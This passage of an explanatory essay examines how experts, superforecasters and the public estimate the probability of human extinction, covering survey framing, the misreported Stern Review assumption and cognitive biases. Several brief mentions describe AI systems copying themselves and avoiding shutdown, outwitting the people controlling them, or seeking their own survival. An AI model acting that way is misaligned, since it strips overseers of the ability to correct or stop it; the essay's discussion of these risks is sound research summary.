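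Ratios like these exaggerate the practical disagreement. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million and someone who puts it at one in 100 billion would probably both ignore it. The ratio between 0.1% and 50% is much smaller, but that difference matters far more. Most of the AI experts' estimates for 2100 fell between about 0.1% and near certainty.

The very low answers matter when someone combines the forecasts. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says one in 100 billion. Their ordinary average is 5%. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Here it is one in a million, so the choice of method changes the result by a factor of 50,000.

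The estimates vary so widely partly because nothing limits how wrong a guess can be. titotal compares estimating the risk of extinction with guessing the population of Tanzania. Most people don't know the population, but they know it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion. There is no similar lower limit for the probability of extinction from bioterrorism.

Even good data may not make these estimates much more reliable. Researchers recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found a regular pattern in which deadlier attacks are rarer. titotal extended the pattern to an attack that kills everyone and got a chance of three in a billion over the next 50 years, a figure he advises readers not to take very seriously. The death tolls in the data span a factor of about 1,000, and the calculation extends the pattern across a further factor of ten million.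 If the pattern, drawn as a line on a graph, curved down only slightly, the chance could be a thousand times lower. New weapons could also make the chance much higher.

When someone estimates the chance of a disaster by breaking it into steps, as Carlsmith did for AI, errors in the steps multiply. If each of four steps is too low by a factor of three, the result is too low by a factor of 81. titotal gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages of the race for the Republican nomination, and so a 2% chance of winning it. Trump won, and Silver had probably paid too little attention to how the stages were connected, since a candidate who survives the early ones has shown that he is stronger than he looked. Carlsmith's conditional probabilities allow for such connections, but people may find it hard to imagine fully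 how much the earlier steps would change their view.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

If people disagreed mainly because they had not heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should narrow their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with the two groups from the previous section who disagreed about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 worried participants were experts recommended by members of the effective altruism movement and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The institute picked people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between the groups is weak evidence about experts in general, and how much it narrowed is more informative.

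The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. A permanent tyranny over a rich and populous world would not have counted.

Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. That fall was partly due to events outside the project. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

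Expectations about the near future explain little of the remaining gap. One of the most informative questions the participants identified was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average.

An average can make such a question look less useful than it is. The institute gives the example of a worried person who puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, her estimate will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely they are, is:

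0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A consistent person can't expect her estimate to rise or fall on average, because if she did, she should change it now. But one of the two results would still cut her estimate by three quarters.

The two groups seem to have started from different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, which makes the sudden end of humanity unlikely. The worried participants observed that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans spread to new continents and many large mammals died out. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see AI systems display dangerous abilities.

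The tournament's 38 outcomes don't clearly support either view. Forecasters who expected slow change would have done well on hydrogen and carbon capture and badly on AI. The groups also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

For both groups, one of the most informative future events was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks people would mainly take this as a sign that new evidence had appeared, which is a sensible reason to update. But it also means that people in the same circle don't reach their estimates independently, so eleven similar answers from a close community are weaker evidence than eleven from strangers.

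### How an assumption became an estimate

The Stern Review on the economics of climate change needed a way to compare benefits to people today with benefits to people in the future. Economists often give less weight to later benefits simply because they come later. Nicholas Stern considered this unethical, but accepted one reason for doing it, which was that future people might never exist. He therefore assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. If that continued for a century, the total risk would be:

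1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%

The assumption kept benefits to distant generations from adding up to infinity. As a forecast, it would be very bold, because it implies that humanity has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years.

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) said that the review had "suggested" a 0.1% annual chance of extinction. In a large quotation on its own page, the report went further, calling the figure an estimate and adding that, if it was correct, a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016), an essay by a specialist in risk communication, describes what happened next.

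On 29 April 2016, The Atlantic published *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (Meyer, 2016), an article about the report. It said that the Stern Review had estimated the annual risk, and that the Global Challenges Foundation, the report's publisher, estimated a 9.5% chance of extinction within a hundred years. It left out the condition that the 9.5% applied only if the annual risk was 0.1%, which Stern had assumed. Five days later, *Don't Worry About Car Crashes* (Geier, 2016) told Fortune readers that they were more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car accident. A summary on the technology site Slashdot, *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely* (HughPickens.com), attributed the 0.1% risk to climate change or accidental nuclear war, although Stern's assumption was not about any particular cause.

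A critic on Tumblr pointed out the mistake. The report's authors accepted the criticism, published a correction that linked to it, and got The Atlantic to change its article. The magazine explained in a note that the figure was an economic modelling assumption, but gave it as a ".01 chance". As Sandman observes, 0.1% is 0.001, so the magazine's figure was ten times too large.

People have used the 0.1% annual figure as evidence even though it was presented as an assumption. VICE's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained* correctly calls it an assumption, but then converts it to 9.5% per century and compares that with the Oxford conference's 19% and Rees's 50%. By the end, the article says that dying in an existential catastrophe is more likely than dying in a car accident, according to "the best current estimates". The comparison makes 9.5% look cautious, but nobody derived it from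 evidence, and other people's higher guesses don't support it.

Sandman describes a similar case from 2004, when an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control put assumptions about a flu pandemic into a computer model. The model produced a figure of 2 to 7.4 million deaths, which news organisations widely reported as the agency's prediction for a bird flu pandemic.

### Whether to give a number at all

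Some people conclude from these problems that experts should not publish probabilities of extinction. titotal thinks the uncertainty is so great that the figures are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. A researcher writing in Scientific American also doubted that such forecasts were useful to policymakers. He and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, instead tried to work out in detail how AI could kill everyone. Describing how a disaster would unfold can show where to intervene, even if nobody knows how likely it is.

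The usual reply to people who refuse to give a number is that they still have to decide what to do, and their decision will imply one. Tetlock and colleagues make this argument against Nassim Taleb, a writer on extreme events. Taleb and his co-authors dismiss forecasting tournaments as a way to study rare catastrophes, and would rather raise many false alarms than miss a threat that could ruin everything. But they accept that some warnings are frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues answer that nobody can separate frivolous warnings from serious ones without judging how likely each disaster is. Without such judgments, anyone with a frightening enough story could stop genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator.

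The reply is right that decisions depend on probabilities, but a decision usually implies only a limit on a probability. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion to make extinction slightly less likely, and values each of eight billion lives at $1 million. The lives are worth $8,000 trillion in total, so the measure is worth its cost if it reduces the probability of extinction by at least one in eight million. A government that refuses, and cares only about costs and lives saved, must think the measure would reduce the probability by less than that. It need not have a view on whether the total risk is 1% or 10%.

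People can sometimes agree on what to do while disagreeing widely about the risk. In the 2023 project, one of the sceptics told the Forecasting Research Institute that the same policies were needed whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. A rough range would be enough for that choice, but not if it ran from 1% down to one in a billion, because the answer might then change from spending a great deal to spending nothing.

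Better forecasts can also reduce the number of false alarms raised in catching real threats. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical forecasters whose skill roughly matches what earlier tournaments found. To catch 84% of real threats, ordinary forecasters would have to raise false alarms in 67% of the cases without a threat, and superforecasters in only 50%. They also ask whether a US president who heard warnings of a pandemic in late 2019 would have been more likely to act if the people briefing him had a scored record of past forecasts. Analysts could build such a record for epidemics, which happen fairly often, but for extinction they can build one only on smaller events that might lead to it, and nobody yet knows which events those are.

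## What the public says when asked

If people take humanity's survival for granted, they should give its end a lower probability than those who have studied the dangers. The organisers of the 2022 tournament put the same questions about extinction to 912 US college graduates recruited online. The median graduate gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100, five times the superforecasters' estimate and only slightly below the experts'. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger says he first wondered whether he had learned anything by asking the superforecasters and experts.

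The researchers then asked people from the same sample again in a different way. They first gave ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance that a person dies from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Then they asked people to complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance" for each danger. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was now 1 in 15 million.

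| Who answered, and how | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, as a percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, as a percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Graduates, as a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Graduates, as odds after ten examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

Five per cent is 1 in 20, so the graduates' median fell by a factor of 750,000. They seemed about as worried as the experts in their first answers, but in their second they rated humanity's end less likely than a particular baby growing up to be president. The second answers can't fairly be compared with the experts' figures, because the experts answered only in percentages.

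### Two changes at once

The researchers changed both the scale and the information that came with it, and either could have lowered the answers.

People who write a percentage usually choose a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, so someone who only wants to say that extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 2%. With odds, 1 in a million is as easy to write as 1 in 50. Odds may also sound more alarming. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20 people", so they may choose longer odds to express the same low level of alarm. But that finding is about how people read numbers rather than how they come up with them, and the effect would have to be enormous to explain a 750,000-fold drop.

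The examples may have mattered more. People who have just read about 1 in 10 million may start from that number, which psychologists call anchoring. Karger's team later repeated the exercise without the rarest of the examples, and several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger thinks these people may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their answer means "as unlikely as anything you have shown me", and they would give a different number if they were shown a different list.

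To separate the two causes, researchers would need four groups: percentages without examples, percentages with examples (such as a chance of about 0.0003% of dying from lightning), odds without examples, and odds with examples. The tournament's organisers compared only the first and last. By September 2024 they had not tried the new question on superforecasters or experts, and nobody seems to have published results since then from such a test or from one that separates the causes. Karger mentioned a larger experiment, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking about rare events had produced more accurate answers than others. At that point it had only a few hundred participants.

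Experts would probably change their answers less than the graduates did, because many had settled views before the tournament. But if the new question lowered the experts' median by a factor of only 1,000, that median would still fall from 6% to about 1 in 17,000.

### A feeling turned into a number

We can't assume that either of the graduates' answers is what they really believe. Karger recounts that a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%. That is five times the median estimate of the tournament's AI experts, so someone who read only her number would think she was a pessimist.

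Examples can improve a guess. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to one in 70,000, close to the correct figure of about one in 50,000. Karger could tell that the example had helped because there are statistics on deaths from stings, but there are none on human extinction, so nobody can tell which version of the question brought the graduates closer to the truth.

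Many people may have no probability in mind until someone asks for one. They may just feel that extinction is unlikely and turn that feeling into a number using whatever cues are in the question. If so, a graduate who wrote 2% in the first survey and 1 in 30 million in the second may not have changed her mind.

### What people type into a blank box

In July 2018, an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism asked American online workers how likely humans were to die out within 50, 100 and 500 years. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports the answers of 395 of them, who typed a percentage into a blank box.

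| | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Mean | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Answered 0% | 34% | 20% | 7% |
| Answered 1% | 19% | 12% | 9% |
| Answered 50% or more | 6% | 13% | 30% |

The median for 100 years is 5%, the same as the graduates'. Coleman and colleagues also found a US median of 5% for this century in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. It made no difference whether the 2018 question said humans would "go extinct" or "be wiped out".

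Only 3% to 5% of people gave an answer between zero and 1%, although they could type decimals such as 0.1 or 0.001. Anyone who thought the risk was one in a thousand probably rounded it to 0% or 1%. This supports the idea that asking for percentages obscures small probabilities, but it doesn't explain the medians of 5% and 20%, which are too high for such rounding to matter.

The 0% answers are the closest these surveys come to testing the assumption of permanence directly. A person who believes that humanity cannot end should answer 0% for every period. A third of the sample answered 0% for the next 50 years, but only 7% did for the next 500. So at most 7% could have held that belief consistently, and some of them may have been rounding down. Most people who answered 0% for the next 50 years apparently thought only that humanity would not end soon.

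Taken together, the medians are a little odd. A 1% risk over 50 years and a 5% risk over 100 imply a risk of about 4% in the second 50 years, four times that in the first. For the total to be 20% after 500 years, the risk would then have to fall to an average of about 4% per century. Some people may believe that the late twenty-first century will be unusually dangerous. Respondents may also have chosen round numbers that looked sensible next to one another, since everyone answered all three questions.

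Participants' median confidence in the 50-year estimate was 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the most common rating was 100. Yet 49 of them mentioned, without being asked, that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. These results are compatible if people wrote 1% to mean "very unlikely", because someone can be certain that extinction is very unlikely without having a view on whether 1% is the right figure.

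### Scales that supply the answer

Other surveys gave people a list of answers to choose from. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg asked online workers how likely humanity was to end in the next 50 years and offered 18 options, six of them below 1%. He put the question in the same words to two samples of more than 200 people each. The median was 1% in one sample and 0.0001% or less in the other, at least 10,000 times lower.

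A median can jump like this when few people choose the answers in the middle. Suppose 51 out of 100 people answer 1% or more, and the other 49 choose the lowest option. The median is at least 1%, but if two people switch to the lowest option, the median drops to that option. The means in Greenberg's surveys varied much less, from 11% to 18%, because they depended mostly on the minority who gave very high answers.

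Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in 2013, and 24% of them put the chance that humanity would be wiped out within 100 years at 50% or more. That is nearly twice the share in the 2018 study. But their lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so a person who thought extinction impossible would still be counted as giving it a 1% chance. They labelled 2 in 10 a "Slight possibility", so someone who chose it for its label would be counted as giving a 20% chance, more than three times the median of the tournament's experts.

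Estimates for AI vary even more widely. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) mention an earlier survey by their organisation, Rethink Priorities, in which the median American gave a chance of about 15% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%. The graduates' figures for the same event by the same date were 2% and 1 in 30 million, so the median of 15% is more than seven times the first and 4.5 million times the second.

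### The end of the world without extinction

*End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, evangelical and mainline Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. About a third agreed that the world would end within their lifetime.

Taken literally, this would mean that many Americans greatly overestimate the risk of extinction. It would also be hard to reconcile with the 2018 study, in which only 6% of people put the chance of extinction within 50 years at 50% or more. The two studies used different samples in different years, but the more likely explanation is that many people who expect the world to end do not expect humanity to die out.

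Billet and colleagues found that beliefs about the end of the world differ in five ways:

- how soon people think it will come
- how far they think humans will cause it
- how far they think God or other supernatural forces will cause it
- how much influence they think they personally have over it
- whether they think it will be good or bad

The last of these separates most religious expectations from extinction, because a believer may look forward to the Last Judgement. People can also believe in both kinds of cause. Billet said in a news release from the University of California, Irvine, that religious people were as likely as others to think that humans play an important part in the fate of their species.

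A larger survey from April 2022 also suggests that when people talk about the end, they often don't mean extinction. Pew Research Center's *About four-in-ten U.S. adults believe humanity is ‘living in the end times’* reports that 39% of 10,156 American adults believed this. Only 10% thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime, so many of the 39% seem to think the end times could last for decades. Among people with no religious affiliation, 23% said humanity was living in the end times. Some of them may have meant war, climate change or the collapse of civilisation, any of which humanity could survive.

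In the study by Billet and colleagues, people who thought the end of the world was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks and supported more extreme action against them. Those who thought the end was under divine control were less likely to support prevention. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that Canadians think about the end of the world in similar ways, but the researchers did not test whether those beliefs affect how Canadians respond to risks.

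### The dangers people name

Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. People answered in their own words. A language model sorted the answers into categories, which the researchers then checked. In 2023, the polling company YouGov had instead asked Britons to choose up to three causes from a list.

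| Cause | Named without a list, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

The 2024 figure for nuclear weapons includes other weapons of mass destruction but leaves out people who wrote only "war". Including them raises the total to 75%. Americans choosing from a list answer much as Britons do. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% of American adults picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

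Nearly everyone in the 2024 survey named three causes, while people choosing from YouGov's list picked about two on average. That should have made most of the 2024 figures higher than YouGov's, but the figure for AI was about half of YouGov's. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may worry that naming it would look silly. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asked a similar question without a list, 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI.

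The public ranks the dangers very differently from the experts. Ord considers AI 100 times as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe, and 100,000 times as likely as asteroids and comets. Britons named climate change more than six times as often as AI, and named cosmic events nearly three times as often as AI. Even the superforecasters considered AI more dangerous than nuclear war. If the experts are right about the order, most people are worrying about the wrong dangers. But someone who names climate change, nuclear war and pandemics has no choices left for AI, though she may still think it has a 5% chance of killing everyone.

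### Polls on AI and extinction

When pollsters ask specifically about AI, many more people say they expect or fear the end of humanity. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of those polled, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two most important issues.

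A word like "likely" is hard to convert into a probability, but even if it means more than 50%, the median estimate in the poll could still be low. If 27% of voters think extinction is more likely than not and everyone else puts the probability at 1%, the median is 1%.

Some polls ask whether people are concerned about extinction rather than how likely they think it is. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 19% of American adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. A separate YouGov survey found that 41% were concerned about some technology ending the human race, while 45% were not. Someone who puts the risk at 2% has good reason to be concerned, since a 2% chance of eight billion deaths is 160 million deaths on average. The polls therefore don't establish that concerned people consider extinction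 likely or that unconcerned people consider it impossible.

People may also picture the danger differently from experts. Android Central reports a YouGov poll for Yahoo from October 2025 in which most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least a tenth of Americans must have held both views. The two views are compatible, because people could use a less intelligent AI to start a war or make a pathogen. But the experts who worry most about AI usually have in mind systems that can outwit the people trying to control them.

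### Whether the answers are too low

When people answer in percentages, their median estimates do not generally understate the risk compared with experts' estimates. Several surveys found a median of 5% for the coming century, close to the tournament experts' 6% and well above the superforecasters' 1%. Individual answers vary widely, however. In the 2018 study, a fifth of the sample gave extinction within a century no chance, while 13% put the chance at 50% or more. If the experts' figure is roughly right, the first group underestimates the risk and the second overestimates it at least eightfold.

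The graduates' odds of 1 in 15 million look too low even when compared with the danger from asteroids and comets alone. Ord's estimate for that danger, one in a million per century, rests partly on actual counts. Adjusted for the shorter period to 2100, it is still more than ten times the graduates' median for all dangers together. Unless Ord is badly wrong about asteroids, anyone who sincerely believes in 1 in 15 million is underestimating the risk of extinction. It is much less clear how many of the graduates believe it, since some people in the follow-up chose whatever number was at the bottom of the list.

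## Cognitive biases that may lower or raise estimates

Psychologists call an error in judgement a bias when many people make it in the same direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), gathered the experiments he thought most relevant to the end of humanity. He is not neutral on the subject, since he later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But he acknowledges the chapter's main weakness, that nobody had yet run experiments on how people judge existential risks. The research is still thin. Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World*, which describes a project on public views of extinction, calls the earlier literature scanty.

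Most of the evidence on these biases comes from experiments about floods, dice and student theses. Yudkowsky assured doubtful readers that researchers had already tried the obvious variations and found that the results held. Other psychologists have since failed to reproduce the results of many bias experiments, so a famous result is not necessarily reliable.

### The largest flood anyone remembers

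People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether an English word is more likely to start with R or to have R as its third letter. Most people chose the first letter because words that start with R are easier to recall, but R is more common as the third letter.

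The same habit affects how people judge risks. In a 1978 study, people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, but disease killed about 16 times as many. They overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. A follow-up study compared their errors with the deaths reported in two newspapers and found correlations of 0.85 and 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match.

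Yudkowsky thinks the availability heuristic leads people to underestimate extinction, and his best evidence comes from flood plains. A 1962 study found that people there treated recent floods as the upper limit of the losses they needed to worry about. Later researchers reported that dams and levees prevented small floods but gave people a false sense of security, so they took fewer precautions. The rare large floods then did so much damage that the average yearly cost rose. These are observations of real communities, so other causes may have contributed, but they show how protection from small disasters can leave people exposed to large ones.

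ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that human extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened. Someone who assumes that the worst disaster in memory is the worst possible one would therefore give extinction no chance.

But availability could also push estimates up. The people in the 1978 study overestimated rare, newsworthy deaths, and many films and, recently, many news stories are about the end of the world. People may underestimate the chance of extinction because they have never experienced it, as the flood studies suggest, or overestimate it because they keep hearing about it, as the newspaper study suggests. Apparently nobody has tested which effect is stronger.

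Hindsight may add to the false sense of security. In a 1995 experiment based on a real legal case, people judged whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Among those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood was too unlikely to need any. Among those who also knew that a flood had happened, 57% thought it had been likely enough to make the city negligent. Telling people to ignore hindsight made almost no difference. Although the experiment didn't test this, someone who thinks past disasters were easy to foresee might plausibly expect to foresee the next one, and so give too little weight to disasters that nobody has imagined.

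### Optimism and calm neighbours

In a 1994 study, psychologists asked students when they expected to submit their theses, and when they would submit if everything went as badly as possible. The students took 55 days on average, 22 days longer than they had expected and a week longer than their worst-case estimate. In another study, only 45% of students finished a project by the date they had been 99% sure of meeting. In a third, people's realistic forecasts were indistinguishable from their best-case ones. If people forecast the next century the same way, by imagining that everything goes to plan, they will leave extinction out of their forecasts.

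Psychologists use the term optimism bias more narrowly, for people's belief that they are less likely than their peers to get cancer, divorce or be hurt in a car accident. Researchers have found the effect in enough studies to pool the results. It is hard to apply to extinction, which would kill people and their peers alike. It might apply better to a company that considers its own AI system safer than its competitors' systems. The public's median estimate, when given as a percentage, is also about as high as the experts', which would be odd if optimism had a strong effect on the public.

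Normalcy bias is the tendency to assume that life will go on as usual, despite signs of disaster. The closest experiment in Yudkowsky's chapter is one from the 1960s, in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep under the door of a room where people were waiting. People who were alone reported it 75% of the time. When three people waited together, someone reported it only 38% of the time, compared with the 98% expected if each had acted as people did alone (1 − 0.25^3). Only 10% of people reported the smoke when they waited with two actors who ignored it.

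The usual explanation is that each person sees that the others are calm and decides that nothing is wrong. In the same way, people may give lower estimates of extinction risk because nobody around them seems worried. However, the experiment measured what people did, and someone who suspected a fire may have stayed seated because they expected another person to report it. No study seems to have tested whether normalcy bias affects estimates of extinction risk.

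### Seven dangers of 2% each

Suppose humanity faces seven independent dangers this century, each with a 2% chance of causing extinction. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.98^7 = 0.13, or about 13%

Someone who considers the dangers one at a time will find each of them unlikely, and may conclude that extinction is unlikely too. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974 that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 52%. Yudkowsky argues that this bias lowers estimates of extinction risk, because humanity could die out in many ways, including some that nobody has thought of.

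The 13% depends on the dangers being independent. If they could only happen together, for instance because a world war would trigger them all, the total would be 2%. If no two of them could happen in the same century, it would be 14%. So someone who gives a total below 13% may be making a mistake, or may think the dangers tend to happen together.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the total risk at about twice the sum of their estimates for the main dangers. If they had underestimated the chance of at least one disaster, the total should have been too low compared with the parts, so this is rough evidence that they did not.

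Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, 2025) tested a related skill by asking 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects to prevent three independent disasters that threatened humanity's existence. Humanity has to survive all three, so its overall chance of survival is the product of the three separate chances. Raising the chance of surviving one disaster from 4% to 9% is therefore better than raising the chance of surviving another from 40% to 80%, because 9% × 40% is 3.6%, while 4% × 80% is 3.2%.

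The participants correctly gave more money to projects that would reduce a risk by more. But they divided the money too evenly and gave too little to projects addressing the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. They did no better when Elga and colleagues showed them how much the full budget would multiply the chance of surviving each disaster. More than half of the people who saw these figures failed an attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions.

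This is one of the few experiments about extinction, but it tested how people make decisions. The researchers supplied all the probabilities, so the results show that people struggle to combine risks, but not whether they would overestimate or underestimate the total. The mistake may also matter less in real life. In Ord's list of dangers, the chance of surviving each one ranges from 90% to almost 100%, so removing one percentage point of risk from one danger is worth at most about 11% more than removing it from another.

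### A story in five steps

Now suppose someone describes how humanity might end. A laboratory creates a deadly virus, the virus escapes, it spreads around the world before anyone notices, no vaccine works, and the few survivors fail to rebuild. Each step has a 60% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is:

0.6^5 = 0.078, or about 8%

Each step added to a story makes the whole story less likely, though the story may still sound likely when every step is more likely than not. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

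In the standard example, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda as a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They asked 88 students to rank statements about her, and 89% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active feminist than to be a bank teller. The first can't be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman thought the students were judging how well each statement fitted the description.

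Professional forecasters make the same mistake. At a congress in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some participants how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and suspend relations with the United States that year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the first question and 0.47% for the second. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension and so made it seem more likely, although relations could also have broken down for other reasons.

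Critics suggested that people misunderstand the words "probability" and "and". The error is indeed less common when the question is about numbers of people rather than percentages. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. Only 25% made this mistake when asked how many of 100 men fit each description, and 11% when they first had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55.

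In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated a later version of the experiment with 1,032 people. They asked how many out of 100 people like Linda fitted a description, and asked the same about James, a college dropout from an artistic family. Each participant saw only one description of each person. The table gives the average answers.

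| Description | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Linda: bank tellers | 9.9 |
| Linda: bank tellers and feminists | 18.8 |
| James: Republicans | 18.4 |
| James: Republicans and artists | 15.2 |

The conjunction fallacy appeared for Linda, with a difference of about half a standard deviation, but not for James. Changing "and" to "and are" to make the meaning clearer had no effect. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues also found the fallacy outside verbal puzzles, when people watched videos of physical events and judged what would happen next. Its frequency varies greatly, and on some problems 10% of people or fewer commit it.

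The conjunction fallacy is therefore real but depends on the problem. It would probably raise people's estimates of the chance of extinction after they hear a detailed, coherent story about it. Researchers could test this by asking one group for the chance of extinction by 2100 and another for the chance of extinction by 2100 through the escaped virus. If the second group gave a higher figure, it would have committed the fallacy. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

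Detailed stories can also be reassuring. Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who says a technology is safe because of five separate facts, when humanity would die out if any one of them were false. If each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

The 8% is also the chance of only one story. With three unrelated stories, each with an 8% chance, the chance that at least one comes true is about 22%. A person who learns about the conjunction fallacy and lowers her estimate to 8% may then underestimate the overall risk, because she has forgotten the other stories.

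### Fiction and vivid warnings

Yudkowsky observes that journalists often mention the *Terminator* films in articles about AI, as if the events in them had happened before and might happen again. He calls this mistake generalisation from fictional evidence. In experiments, irrelevant numbers influenced people's guesses, and he reasons that a whole film should have a much bigger effect, though nobody had tested this when he wrote. Films might also lower estimates, because in most of them someone saves the world, and because an idea familiar from films can be hard to take seriously.

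Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closest to a test of vivid warnings on experts. In a survey of 111 people who worked on AI or had studied it at graduate level, each participant read one of four texts at random:

- a vivid account of how AI might develop in the next few years, by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a summary of the dangers by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher
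- an older warning, by Bill Joy, that was mostly about other technologies
- a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction

Before and after reading, participants said how far they agreed with nine statements, such as that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. They became slightly more worried on average, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. They found Russell's summary the most convincing of the four.

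This is mild evidence that frightening stories don't easily change experts' minds. But only 87 people completed this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The survey also measured agreement rather than probabilities, and people who already know the arguments should be harder to sway than newcomers.

### People who choose the subject

People who already think extinction is likely have more reason to study it than people who think the danger is remote. The average estimate among specialists may therefore be too high, even if each of them reasons well.

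Field found that professions differed widely on whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

The survey also found that participants who knew less about AI safety were less worried. Of all participants, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like their own survival. Field suggests that some sceptics may not know the arguments, which would mean ignorance lowers estimates. But the same pattern would appear if worry led people to read more about the subject, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations.

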